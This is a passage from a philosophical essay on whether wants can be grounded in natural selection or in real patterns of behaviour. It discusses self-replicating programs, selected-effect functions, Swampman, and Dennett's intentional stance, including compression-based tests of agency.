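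One could try to restore the link by having the agent learn its preferences from what usually happens to it, as in the 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and others that Junker and colleagues discuss. When the agent met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor in an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that they prefer spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on.

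More recent work adds emotion to the account. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) starts from the idea that the brain gives certain predictions priority, and Krupnik proposes that an agent's emotional state adjusts the precision of its plans. This may help explain why some wants are more urgent than others, but it is less useful for explaining what the agent wants. Krupnik holds that the brain has no direct access to the outside world and so desires only its own internal goal states. That doesn't follow, because a person can want a letter to reach a friend abroad without having access to the friend's letterbox. The standard models have a similar limitation, since their preferred outcomes are observations. On those models, a perfect imitation of tea would give Nora everything she wanted. They also don't easily fit a father who wants his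 children to do well after his death, because he can never observe that outcome. Friston and others have begun to define preferences over the hidden causes of observations instead, which would at least allow the father's want to be about his children.

That still doesn't explain how the entries got into the table. Friston's supporters usually attribute the entries for basic needs, such as avoiding dehydration and low blood sugar, to natural selection. But selection favours traits that help an organism leave descendants, even if they kill it, as the spawning migration does in Pacific salmon.

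## Does a history of copying and selection fix what is wanted?

Natural selection works on things that copy themselves with small differences, some of which lead to more copies. If copying needed an aim to get started, an account of wants based on selection would assume what it is meant to explain. Nobody knows how copying began on Earth, but experiments with computer programs show that it can begin without an aim.

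### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their simple programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and begin or end a loop.

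In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program, and split it in two again. A running program could overwrite both itself and its partner. Bytes also mutated occasionally. The researchers gave the programs no task and did not score them.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the memory within 16,000 epochs. A simple program of this kind is a short loop. Each pass copies one byte from the program's own half of the joined string to its partner's half, then moves the pointers along. When the computer splits the string, there are two copies of the program and none of its partner. If every copy did this in every epoch, one program could fill the memory in 17 epochs, because $2^{17}=131{,}072$. But when a copy is on the right-hand side of a pair, its partner's code runs first and may destroy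 it. When the researchers placed a single working replicator among random programs, replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote one another. Replicators took over about as often without mutation, and they took over in only 3 of 1,000 unseeded runs that stopped after 128 epochs.

Some of the same researchers later corrected this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, detected replicators before they spread by running a program next to random bytes, running the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and so on for five rounds, then checking how much of the program remained. When programs interacted, they had to test about 5 million on average to find the first replicator. When they drew every byte of every program at random, they had to test about 29 million. When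 they made half the bytes instructions, random drawing took only about 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although they can't spread without it.

Neither experiment shows that copying must arise wherever there is computation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried the language SUBLEQ, where the shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and no replicators appeared by chance. But where replicators appear, a loop that happens to copy itself produces more loops that do the same. This explains why they become common without supposing that anything was trying to make copies.

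Agüera y Arcas draws a bolder conclusion in a later book. In the chapter *Origins* (Antikythera), he calls the replicating code "obviously purposive" because we can work out what its parts do and an unlucky mutation can break it. He compares it to a kidney, which can fail although nobody designed it. In the next chapter, *Survival* (Antikythera), he argues that creatures whose internal models steer them away from death are the ones that survive, so for them, being alive is good. He admits that this is "something like a tautology".

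The tautology explains why most surviving creatures avoid death but, like the theories of self-maintenance, it doesn't explain why death would be a failure. We likewise need some reason to think a mutated program is supposed to copy itself before we can call it broken.

### There because of what it does

If a man rushes out of a café, his friend may explain that he is late for work. But as the Antikythera chapter on survival points out, nobody would say that a boulder is rolling down a hill because there is a car at the bottom. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that functions involve this unusual kind of "because". On his analysis, the function of X is Z if:

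1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because of the pumping, not the noise, so pumping is the heart's function.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse offered a counterexample to Wright's analysis. Gas leaks from a hose in a laboratory and knocks out the scientist before she can repair the hose. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a result of the leak. By Wright's analysis, knocking people out is therefore the leak's function, which seems absurd.

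Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a stricter version in the 1980s. On their view, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait's ancestors. Philosophers call this a *selected-effect function*. A heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, animals with those hearts left more offspring than animals with worse ones, and the offspring inherited similar hearts. The gas leak has no ancestors, so it has no function. The account also avoids backward causation, since the pumping that explains today's heart has already happened.

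A history of selection is a better basis for goals than behaviour because it allows for malfunction. Judged by its behaviour, a miscalibrated thermostat seems to have the wrong temperature as its goal. But a heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, because that function depends on what its ancestors did. A trait can even fail to perform its function most of the time. In an example of Millikan's, most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising an egg is still their function.

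One might object that William Harvey knew in the seventeenth century that the heart's function was to pump blood, although he had never heard of natural selection. Neander answered that she was analysing what modern biologists mean by "function". Millikan said she was giving a theory of what functions are, as chemists did for water, rather than analysing what anyone means by the word.

In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) object instead that selection, which biologists sometimes compare to a sieve, explains why some traits spread but not the physical work an organism does to stay alive. They think selected-effect theorists treat an organism's purposes as an observer's projection, based on what earlier copies of its traits contributed.

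García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that the history is not part of the present organism, but "projection" seems the wrong word, because earlier hearts pumped whether or not anyone observed them. There is also some dispute about how much of the history is selection. *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama 2025) discusses challenges from developmental biology to the idea that only selection adapts organisms to their surroundings, and considers what those challenges mean for selected-effect functions.

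### What hunger is for

A heart has a function, but it doesn't want to pump. To get from functions to wants, selected-effect theorists start with mechanisms that produce an internal state, which then guides behaviour. Put roughly, they derive what the state is a want *for* as follows:

1. A mechanism $M$ produces a state $W$.
2. $W$ causes the organism to behave in certain ways.
3. Among the organism's ancestors, this behaviour sometimes brought about an outcome $O$.
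4. Selection favoured $M$ because it helped bring about $O$.
5. So $W$ is a want for $O$, which is satisfied if $O$ comes about and frustrated if it doesn't.

When an animal's energy stores run low, its brain produces hunger, a state that makes it look for food and eat. Hunger is a want for food because ancestors in which it worked this way left more descendants than those that ignored the food around them.

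This distinguishes a frustrated want from a malfunctioning mechanism. If Nora is hungry and her refrigerator is empty, her want is frustrated, although her brain and body are working normally. If a brain injury makes a man ravenous straight after a large meal, the mechanism is malfunctioning, although he satisfies the want each time he eats. An observer with only a record of each person's movements couldn't tell the frustration from the malfunction.

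The same steps give the swimming system of *E. coli* the function of taking the cell to food. Cells whose receptors and motors carried them up sugar gradients presumably divided more often than cells that wandered. On this account, something has also gone wrong with the mutants of Krembel and colleagues if the methylation sites the mutants lack helped earlier cells climb gradients, whatever the experimenters expected.

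It is less clear that the bacterium *wants* food. The low level of phosphate on its CheY is an internal state that affects where it swims, so it could count as $W$. But the rhythm of the heart also depends on internal states that selection has shaped. The history explains what a mechanism is for, but not which mechanisms produce wants.

A history of selection also leaves several outcomes that could be what is wanted. Hunger leads to eating, which leads to nourishment, survival and then descendants, and selection favoured hunger for its part in all of them. Neander described a similar chain, in which a change to an antelope's haemoglobin lets it take up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, which helps it reproduce. She thought each of these correctly described what the change was for.

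Hunger, thirst and fear all help an animal to reproduce, but only hunger does so by getting it fed. If the last step in the chain of effects fixed what an organism wants, all three would be wants for descendants. A better rule is to pick an effect that distinguishes one mechanism from the others. This rule excludes descendants as the object of hunger, but it leaves open whether the object is swallowing food, having a full stomach or restoring energy.

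Selection also hasn't had time to favour a specific want for tea. Millikan answered that new, specific functions can follow from a mechanism's general function. Her example was a chameleon, whose skin changes colour to match its surroundings. If a chameleon sits on a shade of green that no chameleon has ever met, its new skin colour has the function of matching that green. Similarly, the human brain might contain a mechanism whose function is to produce states that bring about whatever they represent. Nora's want would then have the function of getting her tea, although none of her distant ancestors drank any. Learning during her lifetime could supply further functions.

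But the green surface is there to determine what the chameleon's skin should match, while Nora may want tea that nobody will ever make. Her brain state must already represent tea for the general function to give it the specific function of getting tea. Selection could explain why the state is a want rather than a belief, but not why it is about tea. Millikan had a further theory of how states come to represent things, also based on their history, and explaining unusual wants depends mostly on that theory. For example, someone's want for pi to be a rational number can't be explained by ancestors having made pi rational, because that is impossible.

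### Chemicals that don't feed the cell

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported experiments on what attracts *E. coli*. He put thin glass tubes of various chemicals into liquid containing the bacteria and counted how many swam inside. Cells swam toward some chemicals they could not use as food, including D-fucose, a close relative of the sugar galactose. Mutants that could no longer metabolise galactose still swam toward it. Other chemicals, such as glycerol, fed the cells without attracting them. Adler also found mutants that metabolised galactose normally but didn't swim toward it.

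He concluded that the cells detect the chemicals themselves, rather than any benefit from digesting them. Biologists learned from this that bacteria have specific chemical receptors. As with methylaspartate, we can also ask whether a cell that reaches such a chemical has reached its goal.

Selected-effect theorists have one clear advantage here, because they can use a cell's ancestry, instead of purposes like a navy's, to show that the cell has been fooled. Suppose D-fucose did nothing to help earlier cells survive. Then it doesn't help explain why present cells have the receptor, and reaching it isn't the receptor's function. A cell in a tube of D-fucose has therefore been fooled, like the torpedo that went for the decoy.

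But this doesn't tell us whether the goal is galactose or food. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark thing moving past it, including pellets that experimenters throw. Millikan thought the frog's perception represents food, because the frog's digestive system benefited only when the tongue brought back food. Neander thought it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, but happens not to get food.

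Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property may seem to help. A toy might contain balls of several sizes, with holes that let only the smallest fall to the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small and would still select them if they were painted red.

In the bacterium's case, selection would not have favoured the receptor if galactose had not been food, and the receptor would not have led the cells to food if it had not responded to galactose. Both facts are needed to explain why the receptor spread, so selection was both for swimming to galactose and for getting food. The colour of the balls, by contrast, was irrelevant to whether they fell.

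A simulation in the Antikythera chapter on survival illustrates the problem. Its bacteria gain energy under a moving red light and lose it everywhere else. Those that run out of energy die, and those that gain enough divide and pass on their rules for moving. Over many generations, only those with effective rules survive. In this world, every success at reaching the light is also a success at getting energy.

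Probably the bacterium's receptor has the function of detecting galactose, and its whole swimming system has the function of reaching food. But then no single state of the cell has a function that settles whether it wants galactose or food, and nothing in its later behaviour requires one answer. A person who had mistaken D-fucose for galactose might be disappointed on finding out. The question may have no exact answer for the bacterium, which is some reason to doubt that it has a want.

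### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy.

Davidson used the story to argue that Swampman couldn't mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them. The story is a bigger problem for selected-effect theories. Swampman has no ancestors, so no part of him has a selected-effect function. These theories therefore imply that his heart isn't for pumping and that he doesn't want food, even when his stomach rumbles and he goes to the refrigerator.

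Davidson and Swampman have the same physical pattern at the moment of the lightning strike. If one has wants and the other doesn't, then even if the self is a physical pattern, its wants depend on more than its present pattern. Unlike Swampman, the man Wiener imagined sending by telegraph is copied from an original, so he could inherit the original's functions as a daughter cell inherits its parent cell's.

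Millikan accepted that Swampman has no wants or beliefs. Other things depend on their history in this way. If lightning printed a perfect banknote, for example, it wouldn't be real money. But it is hard to believe that hunger is like money, because a banknote's value depends on what people elsewhere have done and agreed to do, while Swampman's hunger seems to depend only on him.

David Papineau replied differently, arguing that selected-effect theorists are trying to discover what wants are in the actual world, not to define the word for every imaginable case. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O, but this doesn't show that chemists are wrong about water. Since there are no Swampmen, a theory of wants doesn't have to fit our intuitions about them.

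This weakens the example as a refutation, but simple things without a history do exist. When Knierim and colleagues drew whole programs at random, some were replicators, though they had no ancestors. On the selected-effect account, the loop in such a program doesn't have the function of copying, but the same loop does in an identical program taken from a memory full of replicators long after they took over.

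That result is acceptable for programs. The loop is there by chance in one case and because of earlier copying in the other, and Wright's analysis was meant to capture this difference. The result is much less acceptable for hunger, because when we ask what Swampman wants from the refrigerator, we aren't asking how he came to have a stomach.

Some philosophers would therefore say that Swampman can have functions without a history of selection. On an organisational account, his heart would have a function as soon as it helped maintain the rest of him. Others could say he acquires wants as he learns which actions get him fed. Both suggestions are easier to believe than the idea that he goes on wanting nothing for years, but both give up the claim that a history of natural selection is necessary for wanting.

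### What spreads genes and what people want

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, such as genes, from the organisms that carry them, which he called survival machines and later "vehicles". A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, even if those effects harm the organism. A Pacific salmon dies after spawning, for example, but may have passed its genes to many offspring. Dawkins called genes selfish because their effects help them get copied, not because he thought they had motives.

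He also pointed out that people can work against their genes, and do so in a small way whenever they use contraception. A couple who use a condom may want sex and not want a baby. If their desire were really for copies of their genes, they would be frustrating it.

The selected-effect account doesn't require that. Selection presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to sex, and sex led to children. If a want is for the effect that distinguishes its mechanism from others, sexual desire is for sex. The couple therefore get what they want, even though the lack of a pregnancy interrupts the process that made the desire common.

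The couple's want *not* to have a child is harder to explain. Selection may favour delaying one birth to help earlier children survive, but it won't favour a want to have no descendants. They must have formed this want through some more general ability, such as comparing imagined futures. Selection could favour that ability because it usually helps people have surviving children, even though they can also use it to avoid having any.

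Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the gap using the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors", meaning mechanisms inside an organism that reject harmful actions before the harm can kill it. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out instead of finding out whether it is poisonous. The taste stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise have removed the animal. More recent selectors act earlier, so an animal can avoid a thorn bush on sight, before it feels the thorns.

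A stand-in can be wrong, as in Heylighen's example of a sweet fruit that is poisonous. An animal that eats the fruit gets what it wanted if it wanted sweetness, but not if it wanted nourishment. Heylighen's talk of stand-ins fits the first reading, but he also says that organisms have evolved values aimed at maximising their fitness, their success in surviving and reproducing. Calling sweetness a stand-in for fitness explains why animals like sweet things. It doesn't show that they like them *as a means to* fitness, and most animals surely have no idea of fitness.

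Heylighen doesn't think selection is enough to give a system values of its own. He regards reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats the responses that earn rewards, as a form of vicarious selection, a stand-in for selection itself. Developers use it to train large language models, but he says these models have acquired only preferences, not values of their own, because they don't produce and maintain themselves.

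In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists may treat a whole organism as an agent with a single goal, such as leaving as many descendants as possible, only if its evolved traits work together toward that goal. He calls this "unity of purpose". Without it, we could describe the organism's parts as having goals, but not the organism itself.

Genes can break this unity. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype. A male with one copy often passes it to 90% or more of his young, instead of the usual half, because it disables sperm that don't carry it. Males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. What is good for copying the *t* haplotype is therefore bad for copying most of the mouse's other genes. Other DNA also promotes its own copying. According to the Antikythera chapter on origins, nearly half the human genome consists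 of sequences that can move or copy themselves within the genome, or remnants of such sequences. Many do no harm, and some have become useful to their hosts, so their presence doesn't by itself show that an organism lacks unity.

A mouse with a *t* haplotype still gets hungry. Okasha's condition specifies when it makes sense to treat a mouse as pursuing descendants, but the mouse doesn't need a single goal to want food. People don't need one either, and they often want things that conflict. A smoker can want to smoke and also want to quit, even though no account of fitness combines the two.

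DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, are sceptical of attempts to give agency a larger role in biology. They consider the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They call this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The bacterium seems to support their view, since its chemistry explains how it climbs a gradient, and the success of its ancestors explains why it has that chemistry.

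Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that the claim that goals do something the chemistry can't would need strong evidence, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is too broad. Someone can find goals useful in biology without making that claim. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that explanations by goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest new hypotheses about how something works.

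DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism does little to undermine selected-effect functions, because these involve nothing beyond mechanism and selection. If a biologist says that *E. coli* swims up the gradient to get food, a selected-effect theorist can treat this as a claim about why earlier cells with the same receptors left descendants. That claim can be true even if chemistry explains every movement the cell makes.

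## Are wants real at a higher level of description?

A single molecule has no temperature, but a nurse can truly say that a patient's temperature is 39°C. Temperature belongs to a higher level of description, a vocabulary that applies to large collections of molecules but not to each one. Many philosophers think wants also belong to a higher level of description. No atom in Nora wants tea, but on their view "Nora wants tea" can be as true as the nurse's report.

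The comparison with temperature is imperfect, because physicists can say how the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules, but nobody has a similar formula for wanting tea. Dennett tries to do without one. He thinks wants are patterns in what a system does, which people find by treating the system as a rational agent but which exist whether or not anyone looks for them.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

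Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three "stances" that an opponent might take to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent works out the move from the state of every circuit and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but far too slow in practice. From the design stance, the opponent assumes the machine works as designed and predicts the move by tracing its program step by step. From the intentional stance, the opponent also assumes the design is good, and asks which move would be best for a player who knew the position and wanted to win.

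Each shortcut risks a wrong prediction. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, but if someone had pumped the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance would help, as Dennett notes in *True Believers* (1981). The intentional stance is riskier still, because it fails whenever the system acts irrationally.

To take the intentional stance toward a person, one does roughly the following:

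1. Treat the person as a rational agent.
2. Ascribe the beliefs they ought to have, given what they have seen and heard.
3. Ascribe the wants they ought to have, starting with common ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
4. Predict that they will do what would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

Dennett's theory may not need to defend its use of "ought", even though the word may look like what a naturalist has to explain. His four steps are a method for producing predictions, and whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on any "ought". Dennett does defend the word, by appealing to natural selection, which he thinks has made people roughly rational. A hunger striker's want is unusual and requires a special explanation, but the explanation is good if it predicts that he will refuse the next meal too.

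Dennett also thinks language makes wants look more exact than they would otherwise be. Someone who orders baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. If the waiter insisted, the customer would name a number, and might then feel entitled to exactly that many. Likewise, until somebody asks Nora, there may be no fact about whether she wants to drink her tea soon or merely someday.

### Bars in the noise

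Dennett had long compared beliefs and wants to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful simplifications but strictly false, and another that they are perfectly real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that anyone can define an abstract point, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Scientists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to describe real forces, and ignore the lost-sock centre because it doesn't help to describe anything. To explain why wants are more like centres of gravity than the lost-sock centre, he needed an objective test of whether a description picks out something real.

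His test involves pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. It then flips some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the message "bar code" and list the exceptions. If the program flips a proportion $p$ of the dots, an efficient list takes about

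$$900\,h(p)\ \text{bits},\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With 1% of the dots flipped, the list of flipped dots takes about 73 bits. With 25% flipped it takes about 730, which is still less than the 900 bits of the plain listing. With half of them flipped it takes the full 900, so adding the words "bar code" makes the message slightly longer than the plain listing. Dennett includes a frame like this, and nobody could tell by looking at it that the program had started with bars.

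How many bits the sender saves depends on how clever the sender is. A simple way to list exceptions is to give each flipped dot's position, which takes 10 bits per dot. Nine flipped dots then take 90 bits, not many more than 73, but 225 take 2,250, far more than sending every dot would take. A sender who knew only this method would conclude that the noisier picture had no pattern. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if a description shorter than the full listing exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

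A small example in Gładziejewski's (2025) *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* shows why this proviso is reasonable. He compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit in a description and one for each digit it gets wrong. Repeating "01" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating "01101111" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string takes 16. He picks the 10-bit description as the best of the three. But repeating "01101110" takes only 8 bits and makes no mistakes, and this was true before anyone thought of trying it.

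### From dots to choices

Suppose a café offers Nora tea or juice on 100 occasions. Listing her choices one by one takes 100 bits. If "Nora wants tea" correctly predicts 90 of them, listing the ten exceptions takes $100\,h(0.1)\approx 47$ bits. Picking the want from an agreed list of about a thousand takes another 10 bits, for a total of 57. Because this description is shorter than the full list, Nora's want is a real pattern in her choices by Dennett's test.

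If she had chosen tea only 60 times, listing the exceptions would take 97 bits. That saves 3 bits, fewer than it takes to state the want. Over 1,000 choices at the same rate, the total would be about 981 bits, so there would be a pattern after all. This seems right, since a slight preference is hard to tell from chance in a short record.

The theory also allows for frustrated wants. If Nora orders tea and the café has run out, she doesn't get what she wants, but the prediction that she would order tea is still correct. A day when she orders juice instead is an exception, because the prediction is then wrong.

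But compression alone can't show that Nora likes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a rival theory, in which she hates tea and always picks what she hates most, is about as short. Dennett rules out the rival theory by assuming that people are roughly rational, so her choices support the claim that she likes tea only if we grant that assumption.

### Gliders

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off.

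This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and motion is not part of it. But one arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. Other arrangements, called eaters, destroy any glider that runs into them and then return to their original shape. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without applying the rule to each cell, although stray debris may make the prediction wrong.

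One could build a computer from such parts, using about 10¹³ cells, and program it to play chess. An observer who realised what it was could predict its next state by working out a good chess move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

This saves an enormous amount of calculation, but it doesn't save bits as the bar code did. An exact record of a Life world needs only the first frame and the rule, which together generate every later frame, so mentioning gliders or chess makes the record no shorter. If the physics of the actual world were deterministic, mentioning wants might likewise not shorten an exact record of every particle. Wants shorten the record of Nora's choices because that record leaves out almost everything else about her.

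Dennett switches between the two kinds of saving without much comment. The difference matters because saving calculation helps only someone who finds calculation hard.

### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point against Dennett. He imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can use physics alone to predict, days ahead, the ink marks on the tape that reports share prices, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything. It may seem to follow that people have wants only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

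Dennett replies in *True Believers* that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. The order would have had the same effect on the market if he had dialled with a different finger or used different words, or if another broker had placed it. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*, where one higher-level state can consist in different physical states on different occasions. Martians who didn't know that these ways of placing the order were interchangeable wouldn't understand the market.

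Even if the Martians can calculate what would have happened in each of these cases, they would only have a list of results, however long. To sum up the results, they would need a way of grouping physically dissimilar movements that all place an order for 500 shares. If they found one, they would have our concept of an order, whatever they called it. The same is true of wants, since Nora can try to get tea by walking to the kitchen, nodding to a waiter or phoning a friend.

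Dennett adds a contest in which a human and the Martian predict what will happen after a phone call. The human hears Mrs Gardner ask the caller to pick up some wine, because he is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

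Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who competes against a human is already treating that human as someone who wants to win. He thinks the flaw is instructive because beings who make and exchange predictions have to take the intentional stance at least toward themselves. The Martians must therefore have the idea of a want and have only failed to apply it to people.

### How real is "real"?

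*Real Patterns* places Dennett's view in the middle of five. At one end is Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and wants are sentences in a "language of thought", physically present in the brain. For Fodor, a hidden process produces the pattern in people's behaviour cleanly and noise then blurs it, as with the bars in the frames.

Dennett answers with more frames, in which the program starts with blurred bands of black dots. It then repeatedly drops a narrow window on the picture at random and gives every dot in the window whichever colour is in the majority there. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no part of the process contained any. He suspects that people's wants become sharp in a similar way, when people put something much messier into words. He argues that the pattern in behaviour would be real whether or not the language of thought is correct. He doesn't claim to have refuted Fodor,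 and in 1981 he even expected some version of the language of thought to turn out to be correct.

Donald Davidson, like Dennett, located the pattern in behaviour, but thought that rival interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only from the observer's point of view. Dennett objects that this would put talk of wants on a level with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. People who bet on what others want do much better than chance, but astrologers have not made money by betting on their predictions. Paul Churchland went furthest, expecting neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and wants altogether.

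### An orbit compresses too

Astronomers can summarise centuries of a planet's positions in a few numbers, so an orbit is a real pattern by Dennett's test. But planets don't want to orbit the sun, so if wants are real patterns, something must distinguish them from other real patterns.

A system doesn't have a real want just because its behaviour is consistent with having a goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes to test whether a system's physical dynamics fit a reading on which it has beliefs and acts optimally on them. But McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use their own framework, in which a theorist imagines what surroundings the system "believes" it is in and what would count as success there, then checks whether the system does whatever makes success most likely. They prove that every system has such a reading in this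 framework, and some of the readings are as trivial as saying that a mouse wandering in a grid without cheese is pursuing cheese. McGregor and colleagues accept this, and think it a strength that one system can have many readings.

Dennett answers that we have to learn something from the intentional stance that we didn't already know. He imagines someone claiming that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but the speaker already knew that and chose the belief and the want to fit. Similarly, Newton's laws already predict an orbit, so attributing a want to go round the sun adds nothing.

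On its own, this answer makes wants depend on what the observer knows. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a firmer rule, the "unity condition". We may explain behaviour by a want only if the want unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single link between stimulus and movement covers every case, so we need not mention wanting food. But another animal may run, swim, climb or kill, prompted by different sights, sounds and smells. If the only thing these episodes share is that each tends to get it food, it wants food.

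This condition rules out the orbit and the thermostat. It probably rules out *E. coli* too, since everything that attracts the cell does so by making tumbles rarer. Fabre's less flexible wasps would also fail. Bennett regards the condition as a matter of degree, so there may be no sharp line between wasps that want something and wasps that don't.

An animal's want for food would still exist if neuroscientists found a single circuit behind all its searches for food, as long as the circuit connected many kinds of stimulus to many kinds of movement. Such a circuit would not be a fixed link between one stimulus and one response, which is what the condition for a want excludes.

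Bennett also has a way to identify mistakes. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes snaps at a piece of bark blowing past. It might want flies, or it might want any small dark thing. If it has other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies and was wrong about the bark. This test improves on asking what the snapping mechanism evolved to do, because it draws on the rest of the animal's behaviour. But it works only for animals with enough other behaviour.

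Evolution still has a place in Bennett's account. If an animal's running and climbing had got it food only by coincidence, they would give us no reason to expect it to dig for food. Its success is not a coincidence if selection favoured a whole set of mechanisms for getting food, or if the animal learns what gets it fed. On this view, a history of selection or learning explains why the pattern of food-getting behaviour is reliable, but the want consists in the pattern, not the history.

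### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A *device* description says how a system responds to each input. An *agent* description says what the system is trying to achieve and assumes that it mostly acts accordingly. Each gives some probability to the system's actual behaviour, and if the observer starts out undecided, then

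$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}.$$

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as something with wants, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. Saying that this network wants to win at Go is much shorter than describing it as a device, which takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

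Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. In the agent description, it heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The table gives the path's surprisal under each description, in nats, where lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
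|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the agent description is 6.85 nats (about 10 bits) shorter than the device description, which makes the path roughly 940 times as probable under the agent description. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because the method allowed for such a change. Without that allowance, the agent description requires 92.1 nats and the device description is the better one.

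The random path is like the frame with half its dots flipped. Listing 100 moves, with four options each, takes $100\ln 4\approx 138.6$ nats, and both descriptions take more than that. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because it has no third option.

The result for the wall-follower is less convincing than it looks, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons. An observer might say that this triangle wants to stay near the walls, and adding that goal to the list might have changed the result. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and call the probability subjective.

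They also notice a problem with measuring descriptions by length alone. A device description can include a program that works out the best moves for any goal, followed by a particular goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the fixed length of that program. They suggest also counting how long a description takes to run, which helps preserve the distinction between agents and devices. As in the Game of Life, much of the saving from describing a system by its goals is in computation.

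### Brown, Jones and Ella

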